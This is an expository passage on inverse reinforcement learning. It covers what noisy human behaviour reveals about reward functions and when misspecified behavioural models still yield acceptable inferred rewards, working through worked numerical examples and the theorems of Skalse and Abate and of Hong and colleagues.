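Now suppose the person with rewards (3, 1, 2) is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. There is only one state, so their current action doesn't affect the value of the future, and they take the three actions with probabilities 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Their mistakes are informative because they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their rewards, so the learner can work out that the first action is worth 1 more than the third, and the third 1 more than the second. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice.

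The same reasoning works in any environment. If the learner knows β, the probabilities in a state determine the differences between the optimal values of the actions there, and nothing else. So if two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann policy, their optimal values can differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action in a state:

Q₂\*(s, a) = Q₁\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of the best action in each state then differs by Φ(s) as well. Putting this into the equation that defines Q\* gives

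E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S') + γ Φ(S') − Φ(s)]

The two rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Conversely, neither change affects the policy. The same proof works for the maximal causal entropy model with soft values, because subtracting Φ(s) from the soft value of every action in state s also subtracts Φ(s) from the soft value of s.

So the two models have exactly the same ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues proved. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes how policies rank, so a learner with a correct model of either kind always ranks all policies correctly. The reward it learns has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, as long as the environment stays the same.

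Cao and colleagues had already solved the maximal causal entropy case for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S')]

is a reward function that produces the policy π, and every reward function that produces π has this form. They also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function of this kind consists of nk numbers. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. The space of policy weights in which a reward defines a slope also has n(k − 1) dimensions, so noisy behaviour supplies as many numbers as it takes to rank all policies.

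Setting v to zero leaves the log-probability reward, which reproduces any policy. This reward ranks every policy correctly if the model of the person is right, but it is a poor guide to what the person wants if the model is wrong.

Suppose Alice follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, and chooses each action half the time once she has finished the paper or missed the deadline. Under the log-probability reward, working at once is worth −6.64, waiting and then working −6.84, and missing the deadline −8.64. The true values are 2, 1.8 and 0, so the log-probability reward makes each value 8.64 too low.

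What noise reveals about a person's rewards also depends on its form. Suppose a person takes the best of three actions 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 whether the rewards are (3, 1, 2) or (3, 2, 1). Even a learner that knows exactly how this person makes mistakes can't learn how the two worse actions compare. Skalse and colleagues point out that in noisy comparisons, too, Boltzmann noise reveals the size of differences in reward, but many other kinds of noise do not.

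Behaviour reveals more under the two noisy models than under the optimal one only because the noisy models specify how often people make each mistake. That is probably the hardest part of a behavioural model to defend, which weakens the result.

Collecting the information may also take a very long time. If β is 10 instead of 1, the person with rewards (3, 1, 2) takes the third action about once in 22,000 choices and the second about once in 500 million. Their behaviour still reveals all three relative values in theory, but in practice an observer would see them always take the first action.

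### Matching the data to the purpose

Ambiguity does no harm if the rewards that the learner cannot tell apart would all serve equally well. To check this, Skalse and colleagues describe data and purposes in the same way, as things that one can compute from a reward function. Skalse and Abate call these reward objects. A person's policy is a reward object, and so is the set of optimal policies that an engineer might want to know. Data of type f are sufficient for purpose g if, for all reward functions,

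f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

If two rewards produce the same data, they must also give the same result for the intended purpose. When f and g are both kinds of data, this condition means that f reveals at least as much as g. The table applies the condition to a fixed environment, starting with the most informative object.

| Reward object | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Fixes the policy order? | Fixes the set of optimal policies? |
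|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values Q\* | S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy | S'-redistribution and potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Order of all policies | S'-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Only with one state and two actions | Yes |

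Data are sufficient for a purpose if their row in the table is the same as the purpose's row or above it. An engineer who will compute an optimal policy and run it unchanged can use data from any row. An assistant that may have to fall back on a second-best option needs the policy order, so observations of optimal behaviour are not enough.

Explaining a person's motives requires more than any row of the table provides. Under all three standard models, Alice would behave exactly the same if her true reward were the shaped version, which adds reward for waiting today and subtracts reward tomorrow. Her behaviour therefore cannot show whether she enjoys putting things off and suffers for it later, even if the model of her is perfect. This limits what IRL can contribute to psychology, but it does not stop an assistant from choosing well on her behalf.

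The ordering also shows that anything computed from a reward object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If a question cannot be answered from the optimal values Q\*, it cannot be answered from a policy computed from them either.

Some pairs of data sources each reveal something the other does not, so neither ranks above the other. For the bus passenger who gains 5 by arriving on time and loses 5 by arriving late, Q\* gives only the average value of taking the bus, whereas the total reward for each trip would show the two outcomes separately. But some potential shaping changes Q\* without changing these totals. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, but they also found that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment.

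Observing behaviour in more than one environment can reveal more about the reward. Cao and colleagues considered two people who follow the maximal causal entropy model and share a reward function, but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. If the two situations differ enough, the two people's policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The learner finds it by solving a system of linear equations, and if those equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

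### How much data is enough?

These results assume that the learner knows the person's policy exactly. Later work studies how quickly a learner can get close with a finite sample. In much of this work, the goal is to estimate the feasible set, which is the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) finds this idea implicit in Ng and Russell's paper.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of samples this takes when the learner can query a simulator of the environment. For tasks that last H steps, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

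H³ |S| |A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

to reach accuracy ε with a probability of failure of at most δ. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples, and ten times as many states can take up to a hundred times as many.

Another approach is to estimate one reward from the set of compatible rewards. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) assume that the person follows the maximal causal entropy model. They first estimate the person's policy, then select the smallest reward compatible with it, weighting each state and action by how often the person visits it. This selection resembles the first step of the STARC distance. They state explicitly that it does not remove the ambiguity.

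Their bounds imply that the task requires much more data when a state consists of many continuous measurements. For d measurements and values with smoothness k, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2k/(2k + d)), where N is the number of observations, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If k is 1 and there are ten measurements, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data.

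Learning is faster if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features and only the weights are unknown. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. However, their measure of error gives little importance to features that barely affect behaviour, so the weights of those features can still be far off. If some combination of weights has no effect on behaviour, it cannot be learned from demonstrations.

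Their upper bound also holds when the model is wrong. The estimate then approaches the weights that best fit the observed behaviour, again with a squared error proportional to 1/n, whether or not those weights describe what the person wants.

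## Which errors in the model leave the inferred reward sound?

If a person's choices are noisy but follow the learner's model exactly, the learner can rank all policies correctly. In practice, the process g behind the person's behaviour differs from the assumed model f, but some differences are harmless. For example, a learner that underestimates how carefully a person chooses may infer rewards twice as large as the true ones and still rank every policy correctly. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved a theorem that describes exactly which differences are harmless.

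### What robustness requires

The definition starts from a standard for when one reward is an acceptable substitute for another. The standard can be having the same optimal policies, having the same policy order, or lying within a STARC distance of ε. A model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ is an acceptable substitute for R₂.
2. Every policy that g can produce is a policy that f can produce.
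3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ is an acceptable substitute for R₂.
4. f and g are different functions.

If the standard is a distance of at most ε, f is ε-robust to g.

Condition 1 contains the main idea. R₂ is the person's true reward, and R₁ is any reward the learner might infer from their behaviour. The condition must hold for all such pairs, so it fails if the learner would be badly wrong about even one possible person. Condition 4 only ensures that there is an error to be robust to.

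Condition 2 excludes cases where the learner sees behaviour that its model rules out. Suppose a learner assumes that people always make the same choice in the same situation, then sees someone choose differently. No reward function fits that behaviour, so the result depends on the algorithm. Skalse and Abate excluded such cases because they wanted results that hold for every algorithm. They add that the condition is often stricter than necessary. For example, the Boltzmann-rational model gives every action a positive probability, so it strictly rules out a person who never takes one of the actions, but most sensible algorithms would treat that action as very rare.

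Condition 3 requires that f be adequate when it is correct, so it concerns data generated by f even though the person follows g. Suppose that people have a strong or mild preference for tea or coffee, and that we only need to know which drink they prefer. The learner assumes that people with a strong preference always choose their favourite and that people with a mild one toss a coin. In fact, everyone always chooses their favourite. When the learner sees someone drink only tea, it infers a strong preference for tea and gets the drink right. It will be right about everyone, but only because nobody actually chooses at random. If its model were correct, it could not tell a mild tea drinker from a mild coffee drinker, since both would toss a coin. Skalse and Abate regard such successes as spurious, because they depend on g avoiding exactly the behaviour that f leaves ambiguous.

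A theory of behaviour may also leave some choices unspecified, such as what a person does when two options are equally good. One can then require f to be robust to every g that fits the theory.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that f satisfies condition 3, so that it leaves no harmful ambiguity. A reward transformation t is a rule that turns each reward function into another. The theorem is that f is robust to a different process g if and only if there is a transformation t such that, for every reward R,

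g(R) = f(t(R)), and t(R) is equivalent to R

Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or the same policy order, whichever standard we chose. The equation is g = f ∘ t, where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. This means that a person with reward R behaves as f would predict for someone with the equivalent reward t(R).

To prove sufficiency, suppose such a t exists. The learner observes g(R\*), which equals f(t(R\*)), and infers some R_h with f(R_h) = f(t(R\*)). Since f leaves no harmful ambiguity, R_h is equivalent to t(R\*), which is equivalent to R\*, so the learned reward is acceptable. The learner also never sees a policy that is impossible under f, because every policy g produces is one that f produces for some reward.

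To prove that it is necessary, suppose that f is robust to g, and construct t one reward at a time. For any reward R, f can produce the policy g(R) by condition 2, so at least one reward R' satisfies f(R') = g(R). Let t(R) be one such R'. Then f(t(R)) = g(R), and t(R) is equivalent to R by condition 1.

The version with distances works almost the same way. Suppose that f(R₁) = f(R₂) only when the distance between R₁ and R₂ is zero, as is true of the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models under the STARC distance. Then f is ε-robust to a different process g exactly when g = f ∘ t for some t that never moves a reward by more than ε. If the learner infers R_h, the triangle inequality gives

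d(R_h, R\*) ≤ d(R_h, t(R\*)) + d(t(R\*), R\*) ≤ 0 + ε

This guarantee depends on the first term being zero. If f itself leaves rewards up to ε apart indistinguishable, that term can also be as large as ε, and the guarantee weakens to 2ε. The construction of t in the other direction does not need this assumption.

The sufficient half of the theorem gives a test for whether a learner that uses model f is safe when people actually make mistakes as described by some proposed account g. The learner is safe if the reward it would need to explain each person's behaviour is always equivalent to the true one, even if g is implausible as psychology. The necessary half shows that no other errors are safe. If f can explain even one possible person's behaviour only with a reward that differs from the true one in a way that matters, f is not robust to g.

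Using the certificate requires a description of g, which nobody has in full. The theorem can test a model against any theory of human behaviour that someone writes down, but it cannot show that the model is safe for real people.

### Four people with the same preferences

Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, and a person's true rewards are (2, 1, 0). The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so it takes the difference in reward between two actions to be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The table shows the rewards the learner infers from four ways of choosing, with the third action's reward set to zero.

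| How the person chooses | Action probabilities | Inferred reward | Best action right? | Policy order right? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | (4, 2, 0) | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, with β = 0.5 half the time and β = 2 the other half | 0.687, 0.212, 0.101 | (1.92, 0.74, 0) | Yes | No | 0.06 |
| Takes the best action 80% of the time and each other action 10% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (2.08, 0, 0) | Yes | No | 0.26 |
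| Takes the second-best action most often | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | (1.39, 1.61, 0) | No | No | 0.32 |

With β = 2, the person behaves exactly as the learner would expect of someone whose rewards were twice as large. The transformation t doubles every reward, which doesn't change any ranking.

The person who takes the best action 80% of the time chooses it eight times as often as either alternative, and the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Here t turns the true rewards (2, 1, 0) into (2.08, 0, 0), which still ranks the best action first but no longer distinguishes the other two. If the first action becomes unavailable, an assistant that uses the learned reward may choose the third instead of the second, which loses half of the range of true reward.

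The person whose β varies, perhaps because they are alert in the morning and tired in the evening, is a borderline case. The learner ranks the three actions correctly but gets the gaps between their rewards wrong. Under the true reward, taking the second action for certain is better than taking the first with probability 0.45 and otherwise the third (an expected reward of 1 against 0.9). Under the learned reward, it is worse (0.74 against 0.86). This is a failure by the exact standard, like the case in the last row, although the STARC distance is only 0.06.

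### What the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates

The table illustrates two general results. If we only need the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to every process that

- gives every action in every state a positive probability, and
- makes the optimal actions in each state the most likely ones.

The learner is robust to no other errors, apart from the possible leniency about actions with probability zero. This follows from the theorem. Any policy that sometimes takes every action is the Boltzmann policy of some reward, which can be found by treating the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, divided by β, as optimal values and working backwards. The learner treats the most likely actions as optimal, so the inferred reward has the right optimal policies exactly when those actions are optimal under the true reward.

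This covers a wide range of mistakes. How often the person slips can vary from state to state, and bad mistakes can be more common than small ones. But it does not cover people who usually get something wrong. If Alice would do best to start a task at once but puts it off on eight days out of nine, her most likely action on most days is the wrong one. The same is true of someone who keeps walking to a café because they do not know it has closed. The Boltzmann-rational model therefore handles lapses much better than habits, biases or false beliefs.

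If we need the whole policy order, the list of tolerated errors shrinks to one, a wrong β. Of the changes that preserve the order, potential shaping and S'-redistribution do not affect the Boltzmann policy, so composing the model with them gives back the same model. Only positive scaling is left. Multiplying a reward by c also multiplies all its optimal values by c, and

exp(β · c Q\*(s, a)) = exp(cβ · Q\*(s, a))

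Scaling the reward by c is therefore the same as replacing β with cβ. Since c can depend on the person's reward, people with different goals can differ in how careful they are without affecting the result.

However, β has to be the same in every state. Suppose that Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 when she has two days left to write her paper and β = 2 on the last day, when she concentrates harder. She works with probability 0.55 on the first day and 0.98 on the second. From this, a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that finishing is worth 3.8 to her on the first day and 4 on the second, although it is worth 2 on either day. The learner still recommends working at once. But it ranks waiting and then working (3.6) above a 0.92 chance of working on the first day and otherwise never working (about 3.5), whereas the true values are 1.8 and 1.84, which reverses the ranking.

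A wrong β also causes errors when someone compares the inferred rewards of different people. If two people have equally strong preferences but one chooses more carefully, a learner that assumes the same β for both will infer that the careful person's preferences are stronger. The inferred ranking of policies is still correct for each person, but an assistant that adds up their inferred rewards to make a joint decision will favour the careful person.

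### Causal entropy, and why scaling keeps coming back

By the same argument, the maximal causal entropy model preserves the full policy order only if the error is a wrong weight α. Multiplying the reward by c while keeping the weight α gives the same policy as keeping the reward and changing the weight to α/c. Shaping and redistribution again leave the policy unchanged.

If we only need the optimal policies, the theorem still gives an exact condition. For every reward R, the observed policy must be the maximal causal entropy policy of some reward with the same optimal policies as R. Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive property of g that captures this condition.

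The two noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, are not safe substitutes for each other, even if we only want the best policy and even though they make similar predictions in many cases. Suppose a person chooses between two restaurants with ten dishes each. At the first, one dish is worth 1 to them and the other nine are worth −3. At the second, every dish is worth 0. The best plan is to go to the first restaurant and order the good dish. But someone who follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 goes to the second restaurant almost three times as often, because there they can order at random without losing any reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the more frequent choice is the better one and sends them to the wrong restaurant.

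A learner that assumes causal entropy is not safe with a Boltzmann-rational person either. Exact robustness is symmetric whenever f and g can produce the same set of policies, because swapping f and g leaves condition 1 unchanged and the other conditions still hold. The two noisy models meet this requirement, since both can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. In the earlier case of Alice, the mismatch between the two models happened to leave her best policy unchanged, but it put the inferred reward about 0.35 from the true one.

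Both noisy models have a parameter for how random the person is, and both keep the policy order if that parameter is wrong. Skalse and Abate argue that this is no coincidence, because in any useful continuous model, scaling the reward must change behaviour for at least some rewards. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour. Suppose that scaling the reward never changed behaviour in such a model. Then R, R/10, R/100 and so on would all lead to the same policy. These rewards approach the zero reward, so by continuity that policy would be the one for the zero reward. This would be true of every R, so everyone would behave identically whatever they wanted.

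Counting dimensions supports the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a policy has n(k − 1) free numbers. If we group rewards that order policies the same way, the groups form a space with one dimension fewer, because the order does not depend on the reward's scale. A continuous model that distinguishes only between these groups therefore cannot produce every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. To produce them all without confusing rewards that order policies differently, the model must also respond to some feature of the reward that does not affect the order. Scale is the natural candidate, and if the model uses it, an error that amounts to a change of scale is harmless.

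The argument gives some reason to expect that a wrong estimate of how noisy people are will often do little damage to the inferred reward. It does not prove this for every reasonable model. For instance, a model could respond to scale only when the rewards are close to zero, although Skalse and Abate find this unnatural. A wrong discount factor or transition function does not amount to a change of scale, and neither noisy model is robust to it.

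### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

The optimality model has no such tolerance for error. In the version where a person takes each optimal action some of the time, their behaviour reveals only the set of optimal policies. Any transformation t that preserves the optimal policies leaves that behaviour unchanged, so f(t(R)) = f(R) for every reward R. The only process that passes the test is therefore f itself, which involves no error.

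The optimality model fails the stricter standard of policy order even when it contains no error, because optimal behaviour is too ambiguous to satisfy condition 3 (except with one state and two actions). For the distance standard, Skalse and Abate proved that the optimality model is not ε-robust to any error when ε is below some threshold E. In the environment with three actions, E is about 0.87, the greatest distance between two rewards with the same optimal policies.

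More generally, a model that leaves no harmful ambiguity tolerates some error if and only if its data contain details that do not matter for the purpose. A wrong β is harmless because it corrupts only the scale of the reward, which does not affect how policies are ranked. The optimality model supplies only what is needed to find the optimal policies, so any corruption affects needed information. Skalse and Abate's result suggests that less ambiguous models tend to be more robust, because they contain more detail that the purpose does not require, although Skalse and Abate remark in passing that such models tend to be less robust.

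How a learner that assumes optimality would fail in practice depends on how it handles data that its model rules out. For the person in the earlier example, who takes the best action 80% of the time, a strict learner finds no reward function that explains these unequal probabilities. A learner that treats every action it sees as optimal infers that all three are equally good, which is a STARC distance of 0.5 from the truth. A third learner might treat only the most common action as optimal, and would correctly identify the best action. This last approach works, but it replaces the optimality model with the weaker assumption that people usually do what is best.

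### Two ways to rule out robustness

The third learner succeeded by throwing away part of the data. In general, though, summarising or processing behaviour cannot repair a fragile model. Let h be any function of the data, such as a rounding of the probabilities or a count of how often each action occurs. Suppose that f fails because f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two rewards that are not equivalent. Applying h to both sides gives

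h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂))

The processed data lead to the same mistake. If f fails because it is too ambiguous, processing cannot make it less ambiguous. Anything computed from a fragile object is therefore also fragile, provided that g never produces data that are impossible under f. This condition explains why the third learner could succeed. The strict optimality model failed on impossible data, and reducing the probabilities to the most common action removed the conflict.

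The lemma implies that if the optimal values Q\* are fragile in some respect, so is every behavioural model that computes actions from them, whatever formula it uses. We therefore don't have to analyse each such model separately, and the result also covers models that nobody has written down yet.

A second tool gives a limit on robustness that depends only on the person. If g produces the same data for two rewards that are more than 2ε apart, no model f is ε-robust to g. Suppose g(R₁) = g(R₂) and f is ε-robust to g. By condition 2, some reward R₃ satisfies f(R₃) = g(R₁) = g(R₂). By condition 1, R₃ is within ε of both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ are at most 2ε apart.

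The ambiguity here lies in how the person really behaves, so no choice of model can remove it, unlike the earlier limit, which arose from ambiguity in the learner's own model. For instance, the person who takes the best action 80% of the time and otherwise picks equally between the other two would behave the same with rewards (2, 1.99, 0) as with (2, 0, 1.99). These rewards are 0.86 apart, so no model can guarantee an error below 0.43 for such people. The Boltzmann-rational model infers (2.08, 0, 0) in both cases, with an error of about 0.5, so even a perfect theory of these people's mistakes could not improve the guarantee by much.

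The exact version of this result has no factor of two. If g on its own leaves harmful ambiguity, no wrong model is robust to g, so a learner never gains from using a wrong model. When error is measured as a distance, however, a wrong model can have a smaller worst error. A learner that correctly models the person in the example might infer (2, 1.99, 0) when the truth is (2, 0, 1.99), an error of 0.86. The Boltzmann learner has the wrong model, but its worst error is smaller because the reward it infers lies between these two possibilities. A learner with the right model could also choose a reward in the middle, so the advantage is not really due to the wrong model.

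### How large a change is tolerable?

For the two noisy models, ε-robustness comes down to how far a transformation can change a reward before its STARC distance from the original exceeds ε. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are free. Apart from these, for any ε below 0.5, Skalse and Abate show that a transformation may change R by an L2 distance of up to

‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin(ε))

where c(R) is the shortest version of R, from the first step of the STARC calculation.

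The formula comes from geometry. A STARC distance of ε corresponds to an angle θ between two arrows, with ε = sin(θ/2), so θ = 2 arcsin(ε). The smallest change that turns an arrow of length L through an angle θ moves its tip to the nearest point on a line in the new direction, which is L sin(θ) away. For small ε, the permitted change is therefore about 2ε times the length of c(R).

We can check this on the person who takes the best action 80% of the time. The shortest version of (2, 1, 0) is (1, 0, −1), which has length 1.41. The inferred reward, (2.08, 0, 0), is at a STARC distance of 0.26 from (2, 1, 0), or an angle of 30 degrees, so the formula gives a permitted change of 1.41 × 0.5 = 0.71. Changing (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0.5) uses exactly this amount, and the result ranks policies in the same order as the inferred reward.

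Skalse and Abate's earlier conference paper gave the permitted change as ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)), which is about half as large as in the later paper. The earlier formula would be correct if the distance were defined without the factor of one half, but both papers include that factor, so the later formula is correct.

Skalse and Abate describe the resulting conditions as opaque, but an example shows what they mean for behaviour. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1, the true rewards are (2, 1, 0), and the model is wrong only about how often the person takes the second action. The margin for error is fairly comfortable, since the inferred reward stays within a distance of 0.1 if the person takes that action, relative to the other two, up to about 40% more often or about 30% less often than the model predicts.

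The permitted change is smaller when the person's preferences are weaker, because it is proportional to the length of c(R). If the true rewards are (0.2, 0.1, 0), it shrinks to less than 4% in either direction. Weak preferences affect behaviour only slightly, so even a small error in the model can outweigh their effect.

### Does it help to know something about the reward?

The definition of robustness assumes nothing about what the person wants or which reward the learner will choose when several fit the data. This could seem too pessimistic, since real people do not have arbitrary reward functions and real learners often prefer simple ones.

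Making the learner prefer certain rewards does not help under the exact standards. If f leaves no harmful ambiguity, all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent, so it makes no difference which one the learner chooses. If f does leave harmful ambiguity, the same data can come from two people with inequivalent rewards, and any fixed choice is wrong about at least one of them. When error is measured as a distance, a good choice can reduce it, as in the example with a reward in the middle. But if rewards that give the same behaviour under f are never more than δ apart, and the worst possible error is ε, every way of choosing has a worst error of at least ε − δ. For the two noisy models δ is zero, so the choice makes no difference.

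Knowing which rewards are possible can help more. Suppose only one of the three actions is worth anything to the person, so the true reward is (x, 0, 0) for some positive x, or the same with the actions in another order. The learner then infers (2.08, 0, 0) from the person who takes the best action 80% of the time. This ranks all policies correctly, because the other two actions really are equally good. On this smaller set of rewards, the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 2.08/x, and getting β wrong doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies, even when the true β depends on the reward.

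The general result for the exact standards assumes that f leaves no harmful ambiguity on the full set of rewards. In that case, f is robust to g on a smaller set if and only if, on that set, g differs from f and behaves like some process that f is robust to on the full set. Restricting the rewards adds no new kind of harmless error, but it makes it easier for a given person's behaviour to fit one of the existing kinds.

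The guarantee holds only if the restriction is true and the learner respects it. It fails if the person cares about two of the actions, and the data in this example would not reveal the failure. Skalse and Abate also give a result for restrictions that are only probably true. If the learner chooses a reward from the smaller set whenever one fits, robustness on that set ensures an acceptable result with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the chance that the true reward lies outside the set.

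## Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct reward?

Nobody can write down the process g behind a person's behaviour, but a researcher can check how well a model predicts that behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that even if the model gets the probability of every action right to within one percentage point, the inferred reward need not be nearly right. A little earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had given conditions under which the error in the reward shrinks as the model improves. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of a large error and different assumptions about which people the learner might meet.

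### The separation condition

A model g is a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward function R. The distance between policies can be the L2 distance between their tables of action probabilities, though the results also hold for many other distances. A model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every such g that produces only policies f can produce. This definition covers small errors in the model, and it is also relevant to small samples, because the frequencies an observer records differ slightly from the person's true probabilities.

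Skalse and Abate proved that f has this property exactly when it separates rewards that are far apart:

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies that f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart

To see why separation is enough, suppose the learner infers R_h from a person with reward R\*. Then f(R_h) equals g(R\*), which is within δ of f(R\*). Separation then implies that R_h is within ε of R\*.

To see why it is necessary, suppose that R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but f gives them policies within δ of each other. Imagine that everyone follows f, except that people with reward R₂ behave as f predicts for R₁. This is a tiny departure from the model, yet the learner may infer R₁ for someone whose reward is R₂. (If f gives both rewards exactly the same policy, it is too ambiguous to be robust at all.)

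No continuous model separates all reward functions in this way, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. Both noisy models are continuous, so both fail. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values two actions at 0.01 and 0 takes the first 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Swapping the rewards swaps the percentages. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. A smaller difference in reward would require an even smaller change in behaviour, so this reversal can happen for any positive δ.

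Sampling error has the same effect. An observer would need about 160,000 choices for the difference between 50.25% and an even split to reach two standard errors. After 1,000 choices, there is still a more than 40% chance that the person has taken the second action more often.

The general proof uses the same idea. If a reward and its negative both shrink towards zero, they still rank all policies in opposite orders, but a continuous model must assign them nearly the same policy.

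The optimality model is not continuous, and with one state and two actions it separates all rewards. This gives no real protection against small errors in the model, because the few policies it can produce are so far apart that a person who departs from it slightly always shows behaviour the model cannot produce. In larger environments, the model is too ambiguous to separate all rewards.

### Does it help to rule out weak preferences?

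People probably rarely have reward functions close to zero, and learners may rarely infer them. But Skalse and Abate show that neither excluding reward functions below some minimum size nor scaling them all to the same size solves the problem if size means the L2 norm of the whole reward function.

The rewards (5.01, 5) and (5, 5.01) show why. Both have a length of about 7.08, but the person chooses between the two actions as before, 50.25% to 49.75% in one case and the reverse in the other. Adding 5 to each action's reward is potential shaping, which makes the reward function longer without affecting any choice. In the general proof, Skalse and Abate take a tiny reward and its negative, then add the same shaping term to both. The term is perpendicular to both rewards, so the results have equal lengths, and the term can be chosen to give them any required length.

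A more promising remedy is to set a minimum length for c(R), the part of the reward that affects choices. c(R) is the shortest version of the reward from the STARC calculation. For (5.01, 5), it is (0.005, −0.005), which has a length of only 0.007. Skalse and Abate do not consider this restriction, but it blocks their counterexample, which works by shrinking c(R) towards zero.

With one state and two actions, a minimum difference between the two rewards is enough for the inferred preference to survive small errors in the model. If the rewards always differ by at least 1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the better action at least 73% of the time. Behaviour can shift by 23 percentage points before the person takes the worse action more often.

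Weak preferences are hard to distinguish from noise, but with three or more actions, very strong preferences also cause trouble because they leave too little noise to learn from. If the rewards are either (100, 50, 0) or (100, 0, 50), the person takes the first action practically every time, and the chance of either other action is below one in 10²¹. The two policies are almost identical, but the rewards are a STARC distance of 0.5 apart.

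Setting both a minimum and a maximum on the length of c(R) solves the problem for the two noisy models. Within those limits, different values of c(R) lead to different policies. A continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a uniformly continuous inverse, so for any acceptable error in c(R), some fixed limit on the change in behaviour keeps the error that small. Because c(R) also has a minimum length, a small error in it cannot turn it far from its true direction, so for every ε there is a positive δ.

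The size of δ depends on the limits, the environment and the person's noisiness. In the earlier example with three actions, the margin for error shrank as the person's preferences became weaker.

### An error chosen to do harm

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The true parameters are θ\*, and the learner infers θ_h by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters under which f makes the observed actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the error by the squared distance ‖θ_h − θ\*‖².

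They do not measure how much reward the learner would lose through its mistake, because they could not bound that loss without knowing the environment. They argue that the point of learning a reward, as opposed to copying behaviour, is to use it in new environments, and some environment can always turn a small disagreement between two rewards into a large loss. The STARC distance avoids this difficulty by considering only one environment.

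For the error in the model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's action probabilities p and the predicted probabilities q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its predicted probability. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. If a person takes one of two actions 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. It is infinite if the person sometimes takes an action that the model gives zero probability.

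Their negative theorem concerns environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions, they construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state and for every possible reward. The observed actions are also this person's most likely ones, meaning those with the highest probability density. Yet the learner infers parameters very far from the true ones.

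The construction works because a model can be close to the true distribution overall and still be far off near a single action. Suppose that actions range from 0 to 1 and that a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines which are best, with low values favouring actions near 0 and high values actions near 1. The learner sees one action close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact, θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are unusually drawn to that exact action, which raises the probability density a billionfold in a window around it. If the window is narrow enough, it contains almost none of the total probability, so the divergence from the model stays tiny.

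The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values, which is too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25, while the theorem requires more than 0.5. The construction does guarantee that some true value is at least half the maximum distance away, which gives a squared error of at least a quarter of the maximum squared distance.

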